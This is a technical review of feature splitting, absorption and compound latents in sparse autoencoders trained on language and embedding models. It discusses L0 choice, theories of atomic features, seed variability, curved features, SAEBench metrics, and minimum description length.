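Their simplest experiment had five perpendicular features, with an average of two active at a time. The first feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. The researchers then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each mixed in some of the first feature. When the researchers made the correlations negative, the four latents mixed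 in a negative amount of it instead. In a language model, the latent for French poetry might contain a little of "not Harry Potter", because the two topics rarely occur together.

These SAEs used BatchTopK with no sparsity penalty, so the pressure came from the reconstruction error. When a feature is present but its latent is inactive, the SAE can reduce this error by building part of the feature into an active latent.

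Suppose that one feature occurs alone on 40% of inputs and together with a second feature on another 40%. Both have strength 1, and only one latent may fire on each input. With one latent per feature, the SAE misses one of the two features whenever both occur, so the average squared error is 0.4. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that tilting the first latent towards the second feature can cut this to 0.15. Changing both latents can cut it to zero, with one latent for the first feature alone and one for the pair. The second feature never occurs without the first, so the first is the parent and the second is its child. The best solution when too few latents may fire is therefore the kind of split described above.

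They also prove a more general result for perpendicular features and TopK. If some inputs have more active features than the SAE may use, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, and training moves the SAE away from it. In a larger simulation, with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88 at an L0 of 5, while a trained SAE with badly mixed latents had an error of 2.73. Choosing between the two by reconstruction error would therefore have meant rejecting the correct dictionary.

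Too high an L0 also causes mixing, but in fewer latents. At an L0 of 18 many latents were still correct, whereas at 5 all of them were affected. SAEs that started training with too many active latents and came down to 11 found the right features, but those that started with too few and went up never fully recovered them.

Nobody knows the true L0 in a real model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a way to estimate it. Latents that share mixed-in components point in similar directions, so the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions should be lowest near the correct L0, as it was in the simulation. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. SAEs near that value also did best on a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks that allows only a few latents per task. Most of the public SAEs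 they surveyed had an L0 below 100.

The estimate of the best L0 is rough, because for one Gemma layer the curve was nearly flat over a wide range. The method is better at showing that an L0 is too low than at finding the best value. It also assumes that correct latents are close to perpendicular, but under the "true features" conjecture, features with similar effects are not. A single L0 may not suit every latent either, as the first-letter study also found. At an L0 of 750, some Gemma latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed.

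### Which latents are built from which?

Leask and colleagues concluded from their stitching and meta-SAE results that large-SAE latents are compounds of small-SAE latents, and that no single width gives a complete set of atoms. Peng and colleagues instead treat small-SAE latents as compounds of large-SAE latents. For example, one latent in the Gemini SAE with 4,096 latents fires on "transform" in several senses. They decompose it into latents from the largest SAE that represent the word "transform", the Transformers films and toys, change in general, electrical transformers, and geometrical transformations. The sum of these and twelve smaller terms has a cosine similarity of 0.975 with the original latent.

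Neither decomposition shows which latents are more basic. If one direction is the sum of two others, each of those two is the sum minus the other. Peng and colleagues also use the latents of their largest SAE as proxies for atoms, so those latents are undivided by definition. Leask and colleagues' decomposition is more economical, since their meta-SAE has far fewer parts than the SAE has latents, but it is much less exact.

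The two sets of results may come from different stages. On the molecular account, a large SAE with too few active latents should be full of compounds, as Leask and colleagues found. Their GPT-2 SAEs grew far wider while L0 barely changed, but in simulations by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, a wider SAE needed a higher L0 because it represents more of the features present in each input. The two Gemma SAEs used for stitching had an L0 of about 42, a fifth of the value that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest for that model. They did not study GPT-2, so it is less certain that the SAE behind the Einstein example was too sparse.

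One measurement supports Peng and colleagues more directly. They compared the directions of the best latents for "a" and for two-letter beginnings such as "ab" and "ap". The median cosine similarity between these latents was 0.144 in the SAE with 32,768 latents and 0.008 in the one with 131,072, so in the larger SAE they no longer share a sizeable "a" component for a meta-SAE to extract. But the number of active latents (L0) also doubled, from 64 to 128, so the comparison does not separate the effect of width from that of L0.

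As an SAE grows, it may keep dividing features that are not single directions, such as the circle of weekdays. Peng and colleagues reply that atoms can produce such shapes through how they fire together. For example, twelve month-related latents in their largest SAE are enough to reproduce the curve formed by the dates of the year. This does not show that a larger SAE would stop at twelve.

All of these tests of the atomic theory use the final output of embedding models. Most work on splitting has studied the internal layers of language models that generate text, which may behave differently. An embedding summarises a whole passage, while a residual-stream vector belongs to one token and also carries information that later layers use. Peng and colleagues suggest testing residual streams next. They did not intervene on their latents, so their work has no counterpart to the experiment on "short",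 in which removing one component changed the model's answer.

*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a separate theory, with the same vocabulary, that does cover text-generating models. It also proves that its atoms are unique under certain conditions, but it defines them with a corrected measure of similarity between directions. In tests on Gemma and Llama models, ordinary SAE latents fell short of the ideal, and a different method found better atoms. This supports the idea that atoms may exist, but not that ordinary SAEs will find them if made larger.

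Researchers could test the two accounts by training SAEs on one model's residual stream, varying width and L0 separately, and then training a meta-SAE on each dictionary. If Peng and colleagues are right, the latents should become harder to decompose as both settings rise, until the meta-SAE does no better than on random directions with the same uneven spread. Broad latents should also fire on the cases they missed at lower settings, and removing the parent's direction from a child's latent should stop affecting the model's answers, because the child's latent would no longer contain it. If Leask and colleagues are right, the largest dictionaries should still decompose into shared, interpretable parts, even with several hundred active latents.

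## Might there be no atomic features to find?

Tests of width and L0 can show whether latents become harder to decompose, but they assume that a model might have atomic features. Several researchers doubt that models have any. If they are right, no dictionary size or training penalty can find atomic features.

### The strong feature hypothesis

*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) separates two premises that much work on SAEs takes for granted. Smith works on interpretability at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

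- **Strong linear representation.** Everything a network represents, it represents as a direction. Smith accepts the weak version, on which networks represent many things this way.
- **Monosemanticity.** Each of those directions has a single meaning that a person can understand in isolation.

If both are true, a long enough list of features describes the model completely. Elhage and colleagues would need such a description to make claims about everything a model does. Smith thinks both are probably false.

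Splitting bears mainly on the second premise. It is unclear whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds and, if it is simple, whether "greyhound" is simple too. Smith doubts that the world divides naturally into simple concepts, and if it doesn't, we should expect an SAE to learn one San Francisco latent at one width and eleven at another. The first premise is compatible with any amount of splitting. Smith also discusses a network with three colours and three shapes, where every feature is a direction, yet a wide SAE can learn the nine colour-shape compounds instead of the six features. Smith compares this to a Borges story whose hero gives every number its own name and cannot see why that is the opposite of a number system.

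Smith disputes the first premise, arguing that a system can know something without representing it anywhere in particular. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such knowledge tacit. For example, the chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because a long search favoured it, and no internal variable needs to store the reason. If a model need not give each thing it knows its own direction, then we can't infer that a larger SAE would fill the gaps in a large dictionary, such as the London boroughs that had no latent in the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet.

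Smith also doubts that a latent's meaning is fixed. In small Pythia models, Smith found latents that tracked whether a noun was singular or plural in one grammatical task, although the examples that activated them most strongly suggested a narrower meaning. Latents that look split may therefore sometimes have the same function.

The atomic theory of Peng and colleagues avoids part of this criticism because it does not need the second premise. Its atoms are the directions that give the most economical exact description of a model's vectors, whether or not a person could name them. In a later review of the essay, Smith calls an atomic model of this kind more defensible, but remains sceptical and would have preferred a title stating that the strong hypothesis *is* wrong. Smith adds that the hypothesis leads to a regress, because if a model understands dogs by activating a dog feature, we still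 have to explain how the feature understands dogs. This is a good objection to treating a list of features as a full explanation of understanding. But atomic directions could exist in a layer even if most of the model's knowledge lay in how it transforms them.

In the discussion below the essay, Smith proposes testing whether a wide enough or well-tuned SAE converges on a fixed set of features, as it should if the strong hypothesis is true. Smith knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models. Later simulations, including those of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, have supplied some, but they used data built from atomic features, which leaves open the harder question of whether SAEs converge on real models.

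### Different seeds, different latents

A simple test is to train two SAEs that differ only in their seed, the number that determines their random starting weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) did this for one MLP layer of Pythia 160M. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

They then paired every latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once for encoder rows and once for decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing.

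Only 42% of latents were shared between SAEs trained with different random seeds, and only 30% for SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B. The share of latents without a match fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine seeds, about 35% of an average SAE's latents still had no match in any of the others, and the fitted trend levelled off above zero.

Some of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting where the latent fires. Its partner in the other SAE seemed to fire on letters inside longer words. Overlap also fell as the dictionaries grew, so the SAEs were diverging. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a useful way to divide up activation space, not a list of the features a model uses.

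Their result does not rule out such a list. They attribute the differences to the SAE loss, which has many local minima where training can stop, and this could happen even if one dictionary were best. In the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, an SAE missed nearly all of the features known to exist.

Agreement between seeds would not prove that latents are atomic either, because every run may learn the same compound if doing so lowers the loss. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agree more across seeds than TopK SAEs do. Leask and colleagues' L1-trained GPT-2 SAEs also agreed closely, yet one of them contained the Einstein compound.

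The atomic theory predicts that different runs will agree on common features and differ on rare ones. The data fit this at the extremes, since the most frequent latents appeared in all nine SAEs and the least frequent appeared in only one. However, many unshared latents fired more often than latents that all nine SAEs shared. Raising L0, so that more latents fire at once, also reduced the overlap. That drop is hard to reconcile with the view that too low an L0 corrupts latents, unless the SAEs already had more active latents than they needed.

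Peng and colleagues also compared their largest SAEs for the Gemini and Nemotron embedding models. About 11,000 pairs of latents, or 8% of each dictionary, had activations with a correlation of at least 0.7, and 27,000 pairs had a correlation of at least 0.5. They suggest that some atoms may belong to the world the texts describe rather than to any one model. But both SAEs learned from the same texts, so the matching latents could also be compounds that are common in those texts.

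### Features that are curves

The circle of weekdays in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B poses a different problem, because it is a feature that no single direction can represent. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that superposition does not explain such shapes. Superposition explains how a model can fit in more feature directions than it has dimensions, but not why the direction for Monday lies next to the direction for Tuesday.

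Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curved shapes for days, colours, ages and temperatures in the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B. These shapes affect what the model does. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from the average for one value to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. They propose that an activation is a sum of points on a few such shapes:

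$$x = \sum_{i \in S} m_i, \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i$$

Here $S$ is the small set of concepts present in the input, and $\mathcal{M}_i$ is the curve or surface (the manifold) for concept $i$. The usual picture, with one direction per feature, is the special case where every $\mathcal{M}_i$ is a straight line starting at the origin.

If a concept is a curve, a sparsity penalty can produce splitting that never ends. Suppose that hue is a circle of radius one. Three latents with directions 120 degrees apart can reproduce every hue exactly, but most hues need two of them at once. If only one latent may fire, each latent has to cover an arc of its own. With $n$ evenly spaced latents, the average squared error is then roughly $3.3/n^2$:

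| Latents on the circle | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 7 | 6.4% |
| 14 | 1.7% |
| 28 | 0.4% |

Each doubling of the number of latents removes about three quarters of the remaining error, but no number of latents removes all of it. The gains shrink quickly, so an SAE will stop dividing the circle once its latents are more useful elsewhere. Where it stops depends on the SAE's width as well as on the model. Splitting could stop at seven latents for days of the week, but shades of blue vary continuously and have no natural stopping point.

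In practice, Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama and found that, on average, they used many more latents per shape than the shape has dimensions, with overlapping ranges. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of this work took place, gives temperature as an example. One latent fires at the cold end of the curve and another at the hot end, and neither shows that there is a curve. Years are a partial exception. Most of the SAEs had latents for the decade and latents for the final digit, which fire once every ten years. Together these form the kind of reusable code that someone who believes in atomic features would hope to find.

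The pieces also depend on the type of SAE, since L1 and TopK SAEs divided the space around the weekday circle differently. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, argue more generally that an SAE tends to detect only the concepts that fit its built-in assumptions. So an SAE dividing a circle into arcs is poor evidence that the model does the same.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curves also help explain why different seeds give different latents, because there are many equally good ways to cut a circle into arcs. A rough calculation suggests this is not the main cause. If two SAEs each cut the same circle into four or more equal arcs, every latent in one has a counterpart within 45 degrees in the other, which means a cosine similarity of at least 0.707. These pairs would pass the 0.7 threshold for decoder directions, but most of the latents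 that Paulo and Belrose could not match had much lower similarities. On surfaces with more dimensions, the latents of two SAEs could differ more.

If curves are the real units, an autoencoder could be designed to find them directly. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) replaces single directions with blocks of several directions. Its sparsity rule depends on which blocks are active, not on how many directions are in use within a block. An activation can then move around a circle within one block without activating more blocks, so the rule no longer favors cutting the circle into arcs.

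On synthetic data made of known shapes, the blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape's contribution, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. In DINOv3, an image model, blocks also gave more compact descriptions than SAEs, and most concepts needed two to four dimensions. In an older image model, InceptionV1, Fel and colleagues found that a well-known family of curve-detecting neurons all read from one continuous shape, so what had looked like separate features were views of a single feature.

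The synthetic test favours blocks because its data fit their assumptions, and the results on real networks come from image models. Blocks also do not remove the incentive to form compounds. A two-dimensional block that contains both "red" and "triangle" counts as one active block, while separate blocks would count as two.

Peng and colleagues reply that the way atoms fire together can trace such curves, and they tested this on colours as well as dates. They gave the Gemini model the hexadecimal codes of 374 bright, saturated colours and selected eight colour-related latents from their largest SAE. They then plotted the eight activations without the decoder directions, and the plot still showed the structure of the colours. The same latents respond to colours in text and in paintings, so they do not merely recognise patterns in the codes.

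This shows that a curve in the activations need not be a unit in its own right. But the researchers chose the latents and filtered the colours after exploring the data, and we would also expect an SAE that was cutting up a surface to produce eight latents that each cover part of the colour range. The dispute is over what a larger SAE would do. If the number of colour latents levelled off as width and L0 rose together, that would be evidence for atoms, while continued growth would be evidence for curves.

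### Neurons as the units

Researchers have to choose a width and a seed for the dictionary because they train it separately from the model. They make neither choice when they use the trained model's own neurons. Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, and also used these neurons to trace the circuits that cause particular behaviours.

They conclude that descriptions based on neurons can be interpretable, despite the old objection that neurons are polysemantic. If this is true of most models, there is less reason to train SAEs on MLP layers.

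A sparse basis is not necessarily atomic, though. A neuron that fires only on red triangles helps keep a description sparse, but it still represents a compound. Neurons also cannot replace SAEs on the residual stream, where researchers have done much of the work on splitting. Other researchers look for units in the model's weights instead of its activations.

### Choosing the level of detail

A pragmatic response is to choose a level of detail that suits the task instead of looking for the correct one. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, a 2023 summary of the work by Bricken and colleagues, described the number of features as a "knob" for the resolution at which researchers view a model. Using few features gives a coarse view that is easier to understand, while using many reveals finer distinctions. Paulo and Belrose also describe finding features as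 a search for useful categories, which researchers can always divide further. On this view, having one latent for San Francisco is no more or less correct than having eleven. One may be enough to sort articles by city, but a study of how the model represents the city's landmarks would need more.

A dictionary chosen for one purpose does not support the claims about *all* of a model's features that made atoms attractive. Smith distinguishes between showing that something exists and guaranteeing that nothing has been missed. A researcher can show that a model represents something dangerous by finding one suitable latent in a dictionary of any width. Ruling out every dangerous representation requires a complete list of features, which a dictionary chosen for one purpose does not provide.

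The pragmatic view also requires a task with a measurable result. A team monitoring for insecure code can compare SAE widths by how many known cases each one catches, but no such test exists for finding problems nobody has thought of. Questions such as how many features a model has would also no longer have an answer independent of the method.

Some kinds of splitting are still unacceptable under the pragmatic view. Someone who uses a "starts with S" latent to find words that start with S will miss "short", whether or not atomic features exist.

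## How is splitting measured, and what does it cost in use?

Researchers can measure absorption in one concept by counting the words that a "starts with S" latent misses. Comparing whole dictionaries also requires measuring splitting and composition. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) assembled eight tests of SAE quality and ran them on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. SAEBench is now the standard toolkit, and later papers take most of their measures from it.

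### Split count

The split count is the average number of main latents that the first-letter test finds for each letter of the alphabet.

This measure is coarse. Jin and colleagues compared four SAE designs on the open model Qwen3-8B, and all four scored 1.1154, which is 29 latents for 26 letters. When they trained a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B five times, the 95% confidence interval for the average ran from 1.02 to 1.17, or about 27 to 30 latents. A difference of one or two latents between designs may therefore be noise.

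The count can also miss the most extreme splitting. If a concept is divided evenly among 100 latents that never fire together, the best of them has an F1 score of 0.02, and adding a second raises this by only 0.019, which is below the test's threshold of 0.03. The procedure therefore stops at one latent, and the concept looks unsplit. *Tree SAE* (2026) guards against this by requiring an F1 score above 0.4 before a latent counts as representing a letter.

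At the other extreme, separate latents for capital and lower-case L raise the count even though both are easy to understand. *Feature Hedging* (2025) argues that such splits should count as faults because an SAE should also be able to represent the general concept.

### Composition

The usual measure of composition finds each latent's nearest neighbour among the other decoder directions and averages the similarities:

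$$\text{composition} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j\neq i}\,\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

The reasoning is that compounds share parts. If colour and shape are perpendicular and equally weighted, "red square" and "red triangle" have a cosine similarity of 0.5. An ordinary BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B scores about 0.33.

This measure misses a compound latent that has no related latents. If "red triangle" is the only latent that involves either red or triangles, every other latent's direction may be perpendicular to it. The measure also penalises atomic features that point in similar directions because they have similar effects, as the "true features" conjecture predicts they will.

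A low score doesn't require any learning either. By a rough calculation, 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would score about 0.09, far better than the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with fixed random directions, which explained only 43% of the variance, compared with 85% for fully trained SAEs. But when they used the best single latent to classify texts by topic, language and similar properties, accuracy was 0.67 with random directions and 0.72 with trained ones, where guessing would give 0.50. Nearly perpendicular directions are therefore no evidence that a dictionary has found the model's features.

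### Co-firing

Both compounds and redundant latents can show up in which latents fire together. *MetaSAEs* measures this with the phi coefficient, a correlation between two on-off variables:

$$\varphi = \frac{n\,N_{11} - N_i N_j}{\sqrt{N_i\,(n-N_i)\,N_j\,(n-N_j)}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens, $N_i$ and $N_j$ are the numbers of tokens on which latents $i$ and $j$ fire, and $N_{11}$ is the number on which both fire. Phi is 1 if the two latents fire on exactly the same tokens and 0 if they fire together only as often as expected by chance. A dictionary's score is the average of $|\varphi|$ over all pairs of latents, and a lower score is supposed to be better.

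A lower absolute value of $\varphi$ is not always better, because absorption can also reduce it. Suppose that "dog" fires on 100 of 1,000 tokens and "Labrador" fires on 10 of those 100. Then $\varphi$ is 0.30. If the Labrador latent absorbs the dog feature, "dog" fires on only the other 90 tokens, and $\varphi$ becomes −0.03. The absolute value falls by about nine tenths because the general latent no longer fires on Labrador tokens.

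Averaging over all pairs of latents is also a problem, because the average can improve while the few badly overlapping pairs get worse. An ordinary SAE with 20,480 latents has about 210 million pairs, and its average in *MetaSAEs* was 0.0023. The paper argues, perhaps correctly, that a drop in this average reflects many slightly blended pairs becoming more independent.

### Descriptions and the judge

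Fuzzing scores test how well a person could describe a latent. A language model writes a description. A second model, the judge, then receives a real example of the latent firing and an altered one, in which random tokens replace those that activated the latent most, and has to pick the real one. Scores run from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing. In a related SAEBench test, the judge predicts which of 14 passages will activate the latent.

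*MetaSAEs* uses fuzzing to check atomicity, because a latent that mixes unrelated meanings should be hard to describe. In its own example, however, the mixed latent scored highest. An ordinary SAE had one latent for the word "too", covering both "too hot" and "me too", and it scored 0.727. An SAE trained to avoid blending had a separate latent for each sense, and these scored 0.681 and 0.174. The description "the word *too*" is easier to apply than a rule about its sense. One could also argue that the broad latent is the real feature and that the other two are a split. Fuzzing cannot settle this, and a latent for red triangles would pass just as easily even though it combines a color and a shape.

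The judge's scores can also conflict with geometric measures. When Jin and colleagues removed a safeguard from their training method, they got their highest score for descriptions, 0.987, compared with 0.921 for an ordinary SAE. But composition worsened from 0.33 to 0.43, and the SAE preserved the model's predictions much less well.

SAEBench's other measures also often rank SAEs differently. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, compared their rankings. The average rank correlation between measures was 0.44 for four deliberately different SAEs and 0.08 for four that differed in a single setting, where changing the measure could easily change which SAE ranked first. Chanin did not audit the absorption measures, which test for a specific fault instead of overall quality.

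### Tests with known features

Artificial data avoid some of these problems because researchers can compare each latent with the features they put in. The largest standard test of this kind, *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About two thirds of the features are arranged in trees, where a child can be active only if its parent is. Features vary widely in how often they occur, and some tend to occur together.

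Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scored each latent as a detector of the feature it matched best. The best SAEs had an average F1 score of about 0.88, while linear probes trained with labels on the same activations reached 0.974. Every feature in this test is a single direction, so curved features cannot be causing the gap. The SAEs that reconstructed the activations best were not the best at finding the features.

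These SAEs had 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because the researchers assume that real SAEs are also too small. The benchmark is therefore more informative about how narrow dictionaries mix features than about how wide ones split them. Korznikov and colleagues instead matched the dictionary size to the number of features. In the version of their test with realistically unequal feature frequencies, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and TopK recovered 43%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones.

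### Detection

In practice, splitting most directly harms people who use a latent as a detector. A "starts with S" latent might miss only 5% of the words that start with S, as in an example from Karvonen and colleagues. But it misses the same words every time, so collecting more examples does not help. If a latent for fraud had an exception for invoice fraud, a monitor built on it could miss every case of invoice fraud.

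Splitting also spreads a concept over several latents, and a user who finds only one of them loses accuracy. Chanin measured this on a public Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents:

| Classification tasks | Best single latent | Best five latents |
|---|---|---|
| SAEBench's original 5 datasets | 72% | 85% |
| A later suite of 113 datasets | 76% | 80% |

Splitting accounts for only part of this difference. A concept in these tasks, such as a person's profession, may correspond to several features in the model itself, and even a perfect dictionary would then need more than one latent for it.

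When labelled examples are available, a probe is usually a better detector than an SAE latent. Chanin cites work in which ordinary logistic regression beat probes built on SAE latents, even when training data were scarce or mislabelled.

### Steering and editing

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations or removing one. Absorption interferes more with removing than with adding. In the proof by Chanin and colleagues, the parent's latent keeps its decoder direction and only its firing changes, so adding the "dog" direction should still steer the model toward dogs. Switching off the "dog" latent does much less, because the "Labrador" latent still supplies the dog feature. To remove the concept completely, researchers have to find every narrow latent that carries part of it.

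SAEBench includes a test called spurious correlation removal (SCR). It starts with a classifier trained on biographies in which profession and gender always go together, so it learns both. The test then switches off the latents most associated with gender and measures how much better the classifier becomes at recognising profession alone. Karvonen and colleagues usually switched off 20 latents, which they considered a practical number for a person to examine.

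As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, SCR scores fell for most designs, even when the researchers varied the number of latents they switched off. Absorption generally worsened too, while reconstruction and descriptions improved. The researchers suspect that splitting caused the worse scores.

The explanation is plausible, but SCR is a poor metric. Chanin tested it on artificial data with an ideal SAE, whose latents matched the true features exactly, and the ideal SAE scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. When the test switched off 50 or more latents, better SAEs tended to score worse. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR.

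SAEBench tests editing with its own version of RAVEL, the benchmark behind the Tokyo and Paris experiment. A training procedure learns which latents to copy from one entity to another, where the entities are cities or Nobel Prize winners. The score averages how often the intended attribute changes (Paris is now in Japan) and how often the others stay the same (Parisians still speak French).

The Gemma Scope SAE scored 0.71 in Chanin's runs. Karvonen and colleagues report 0.87 for a supervised method that learns its own directions, so relying on an SAE's latents lowers the score. Splitting probably explains little of the gap, because the procedure can copy as many latents as it needs, including all ten if a country is spread over ten. Compounds are harder to work around, because if one latent supplies both Tokyo's country and its language, no selection of latents can separate them. Consistent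 with this, Karvonen and colleagues found that RAVEL scores were best when more than 400 latents were active at once. They suspect that sparser codes force several concepts into each latent.

Chanin cites a comparison in which steering with SAE latents worked less well than prompting the model. The latents also did worse than a direction computed by subtracting the average activation without a concept from the average with it. Neither result isolates the effect of splitting, since a latent could steer badly for many other reasons.

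### Circuit analysis

Researchers trace circuits by drawing a graph of which latents influence which others. If a cause and its effect each have one latent, the graph needs one link. If each has split into eleven latents, as the San Francisco feature did in the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, the graph can have up to 121 links for what may be one mechanism.

Splitting may not matter on a single prompt, since perhaps only one latent of each family fires. But when researchers compare prompts, the same mechanism appears as several unrelated small circuits. Researchers usually deal with this by grouping latents with similar roles by hand and treating each group as one node. This takes time, and the result depends on their judgement about which latents belong together.

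*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) describes a case where grouping latents is essential. A latent for punctuation may split into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general, even if the model uses the general category. Each link in a graph of the separate latents would be accurate, but the graph would hide the model's general rule for punctuation.

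### Where finer latents help

Splitting is harmless when someone knows all the latents that a feature has split into. A monitor that fires when either the capital L or the lower-case L latent fires works as well as one that uses a single latent for both. Absorption is harder to fix by combining latents because the cases where a latent unexpectedly fails to fire are hidden.

Splitting can help with discovery. Martin-Linares and Ling consider the ability to find structure without labels the clearest advantage of SAEs over other methods, and narrow latents can reveal distinctions that nobody thought to label. For example, a coarser dictionary would have hidden the latent for base64 that encodes readable text. Once a distinction is known, a researcher can collect labelled examples and train a probe to detect it, so the latent that revealed it does not have to be a reliable detector.

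## When does a shorter description rule out splitting?

A sparsity penalty is already a kind of simplicity pressure, but it counts only the latents active on each input. An SAE can therefore lower its L0 by replacing a few reusable latents with many specialized ones.

One possible remedy is the minimum description length principle, under which the best explanation is the one that lets someone transmit the data in the fewest bits. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) suggested defining features as the parts of the simplest factorisation of the activations. The researchers made synthetic data from a known number of sparse features, compressed them into 32 dimensions, and learned dictionaries of several sizes. They then added up the information in the codes and in the dictionary. For a given error, the total was lowest when the dictionary had the true number of features. They thought that finding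 a similar minimum, which they called a "bounce", in real data would be significant evidence that real features exist.

### The SAE as a message

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, developed the idea into MDL-SAEs, which are SAEs chosen for their short description length. They imagine a sender who wants to transmit a model's activations to a friend, within an agreed error. The sender transmits the decoder once and then, for each activation vector, lists which latents are active and how strongly. The list costs at most about

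$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits per input. Here $D$ is the dictionary size, so naming one latent takes $\log_2 D$ bits, and $B$ is the number of bits used for its strength.

For an SAE on GPT-2 Small with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per strength, this gives 65 × (7 + 14.6), or 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 entries of the activation vector directly, at 7 bits each, would take 5,376 bits. As Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison somewhat favors the SAE, because its reconstruction leaves out 7% of the variance.

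They also consider the sparsest code, in which every possible 128-token text has its own latent and only one latent fires at a time. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so the dictionary would have $50{,}257^{128}$ entries and naming one would take 1,999 bits. The formula then gives 2,006 bits, but the paper prints 13,993, the result of multiplying 1,999 by 7 instead of adding 7. The corrected figure is still higher than the SAE's 1,405, so the example still favours moderate sparsity, but by a much smaller margin. The correction also makes this absurd code shorter than the raw activations.

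The formula penalises width only lightly. Doubling the dictionary adds one bit for each active latent, so for the GPT-2 SAE, doubling gives a shorter description if L0 falls from 65 to 62 at the same error.

### Counting the bits of a split

The formula treats all latents as equally common. A better code uses short messages for common events and long ones for rare events. If a latent is simply on or off and fires on a share $p$ of inputs, the best average cost of reporting its state is its entropy:

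$$H(p) = p\log_2\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

A shorter description most clearly rules out splitting when the new latents share the original latent's direction. Suppose that a latent for the letter "P" fires on 1% of inputs, and that a larger dictionary replaces it with ten latents that have the same direction and divide its inputs equally. L0 does not change, because one latent still fires whenever "P" appears, but the description grows from 0.081 to 0.114 bits per input.

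Ayonrinde and colleagues cite the dozens of "P" latents that Bricken and colleagues found as an example of undesirable splitting. But Bricken and colleagues thought those latents were real, because they had different effects on the model's output. If the latents' directions also differ, they reconstruct the activations better than a single broad latent would. The bit count compares dictionaries with equal error, so it would not automatically rule out the narrow latents.

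Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate compounds with two on-off features, A and B, each with its own direction. The first dictionary has one latent per feature, and both latents fire when both features are present. The second has three latents, for "A only", "B only" and "A and B", and no two of them ever fire together. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, but the second has the lower L0 if A and B ever occur together.

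If A and B each occur on 10% of inputs and are independent, they occur together on 1%. The two-latent dictionary has an L0 of 0.20 and costs

$$2H(0.1) = 0.938 \text{ bits}.$$

The three-latent dictionary has an L0 of 0.19 and costs

$$2H(0.09) + H(0.01) = 0.954 \text{ bits}.$$

Sparsity therefore favours the compound, and description length favours the separate features.

The three-latent dictionary gives the shorter description if A and B usually occur together. If they do so on 8% of inputs, it needs $2H(0.02) + H(0.08) = 0.685$ bits, while the two-latent dictionary still needs 0.938. The two are equal when A and B occur together on about 2.5% of inputs, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.16. Minimizing description length therefore rules out compounds of nearly independent features but allows many others.

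The compound is rejected by only 0.016 bits, and this result assumes that features are simply on or off. Suppose instead that active latents also have strengths to transmit, and that A and B are always equally strong when they occur together. The compound then needs one strength where separate latents need two. If each strength takes more than about 1.6 bits, this saving exceeds the 0.016 bits and the compound gives the shorter description, even though A and B occur independently. If the two strengths vary freely, a single direction cannot reproduce them, so reconstruction error rather than description length rules out the compound.

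### Why code each latent separately?

One dictionary gets a shorter description than the other only because these sums code each latent separately, without using the states of the other latents. If the sender instead used one code for the whole pattern, both dictionaries would need the same number of bits, because they distinguish the same four situations (neither feature, A only, B only, both). That number is 0.938 bits when A and B are independent and 0.680 when they coincide on 8% of inputs.

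Ayonrinde and colleagues justify separate coding with a condition they call independent additivity. It holds when the explanation of several latents together is the sum of their individual explanations, as "big", "blue" and "ball" add up to "big blue ball". A dictionary with thousands of latents has millions of pairs, and nobody could keep track of how every latent's meaning depends on the others. They argue that if people have to understand latents one at a time, the description length should also be the sum of the latents' individual lengths.

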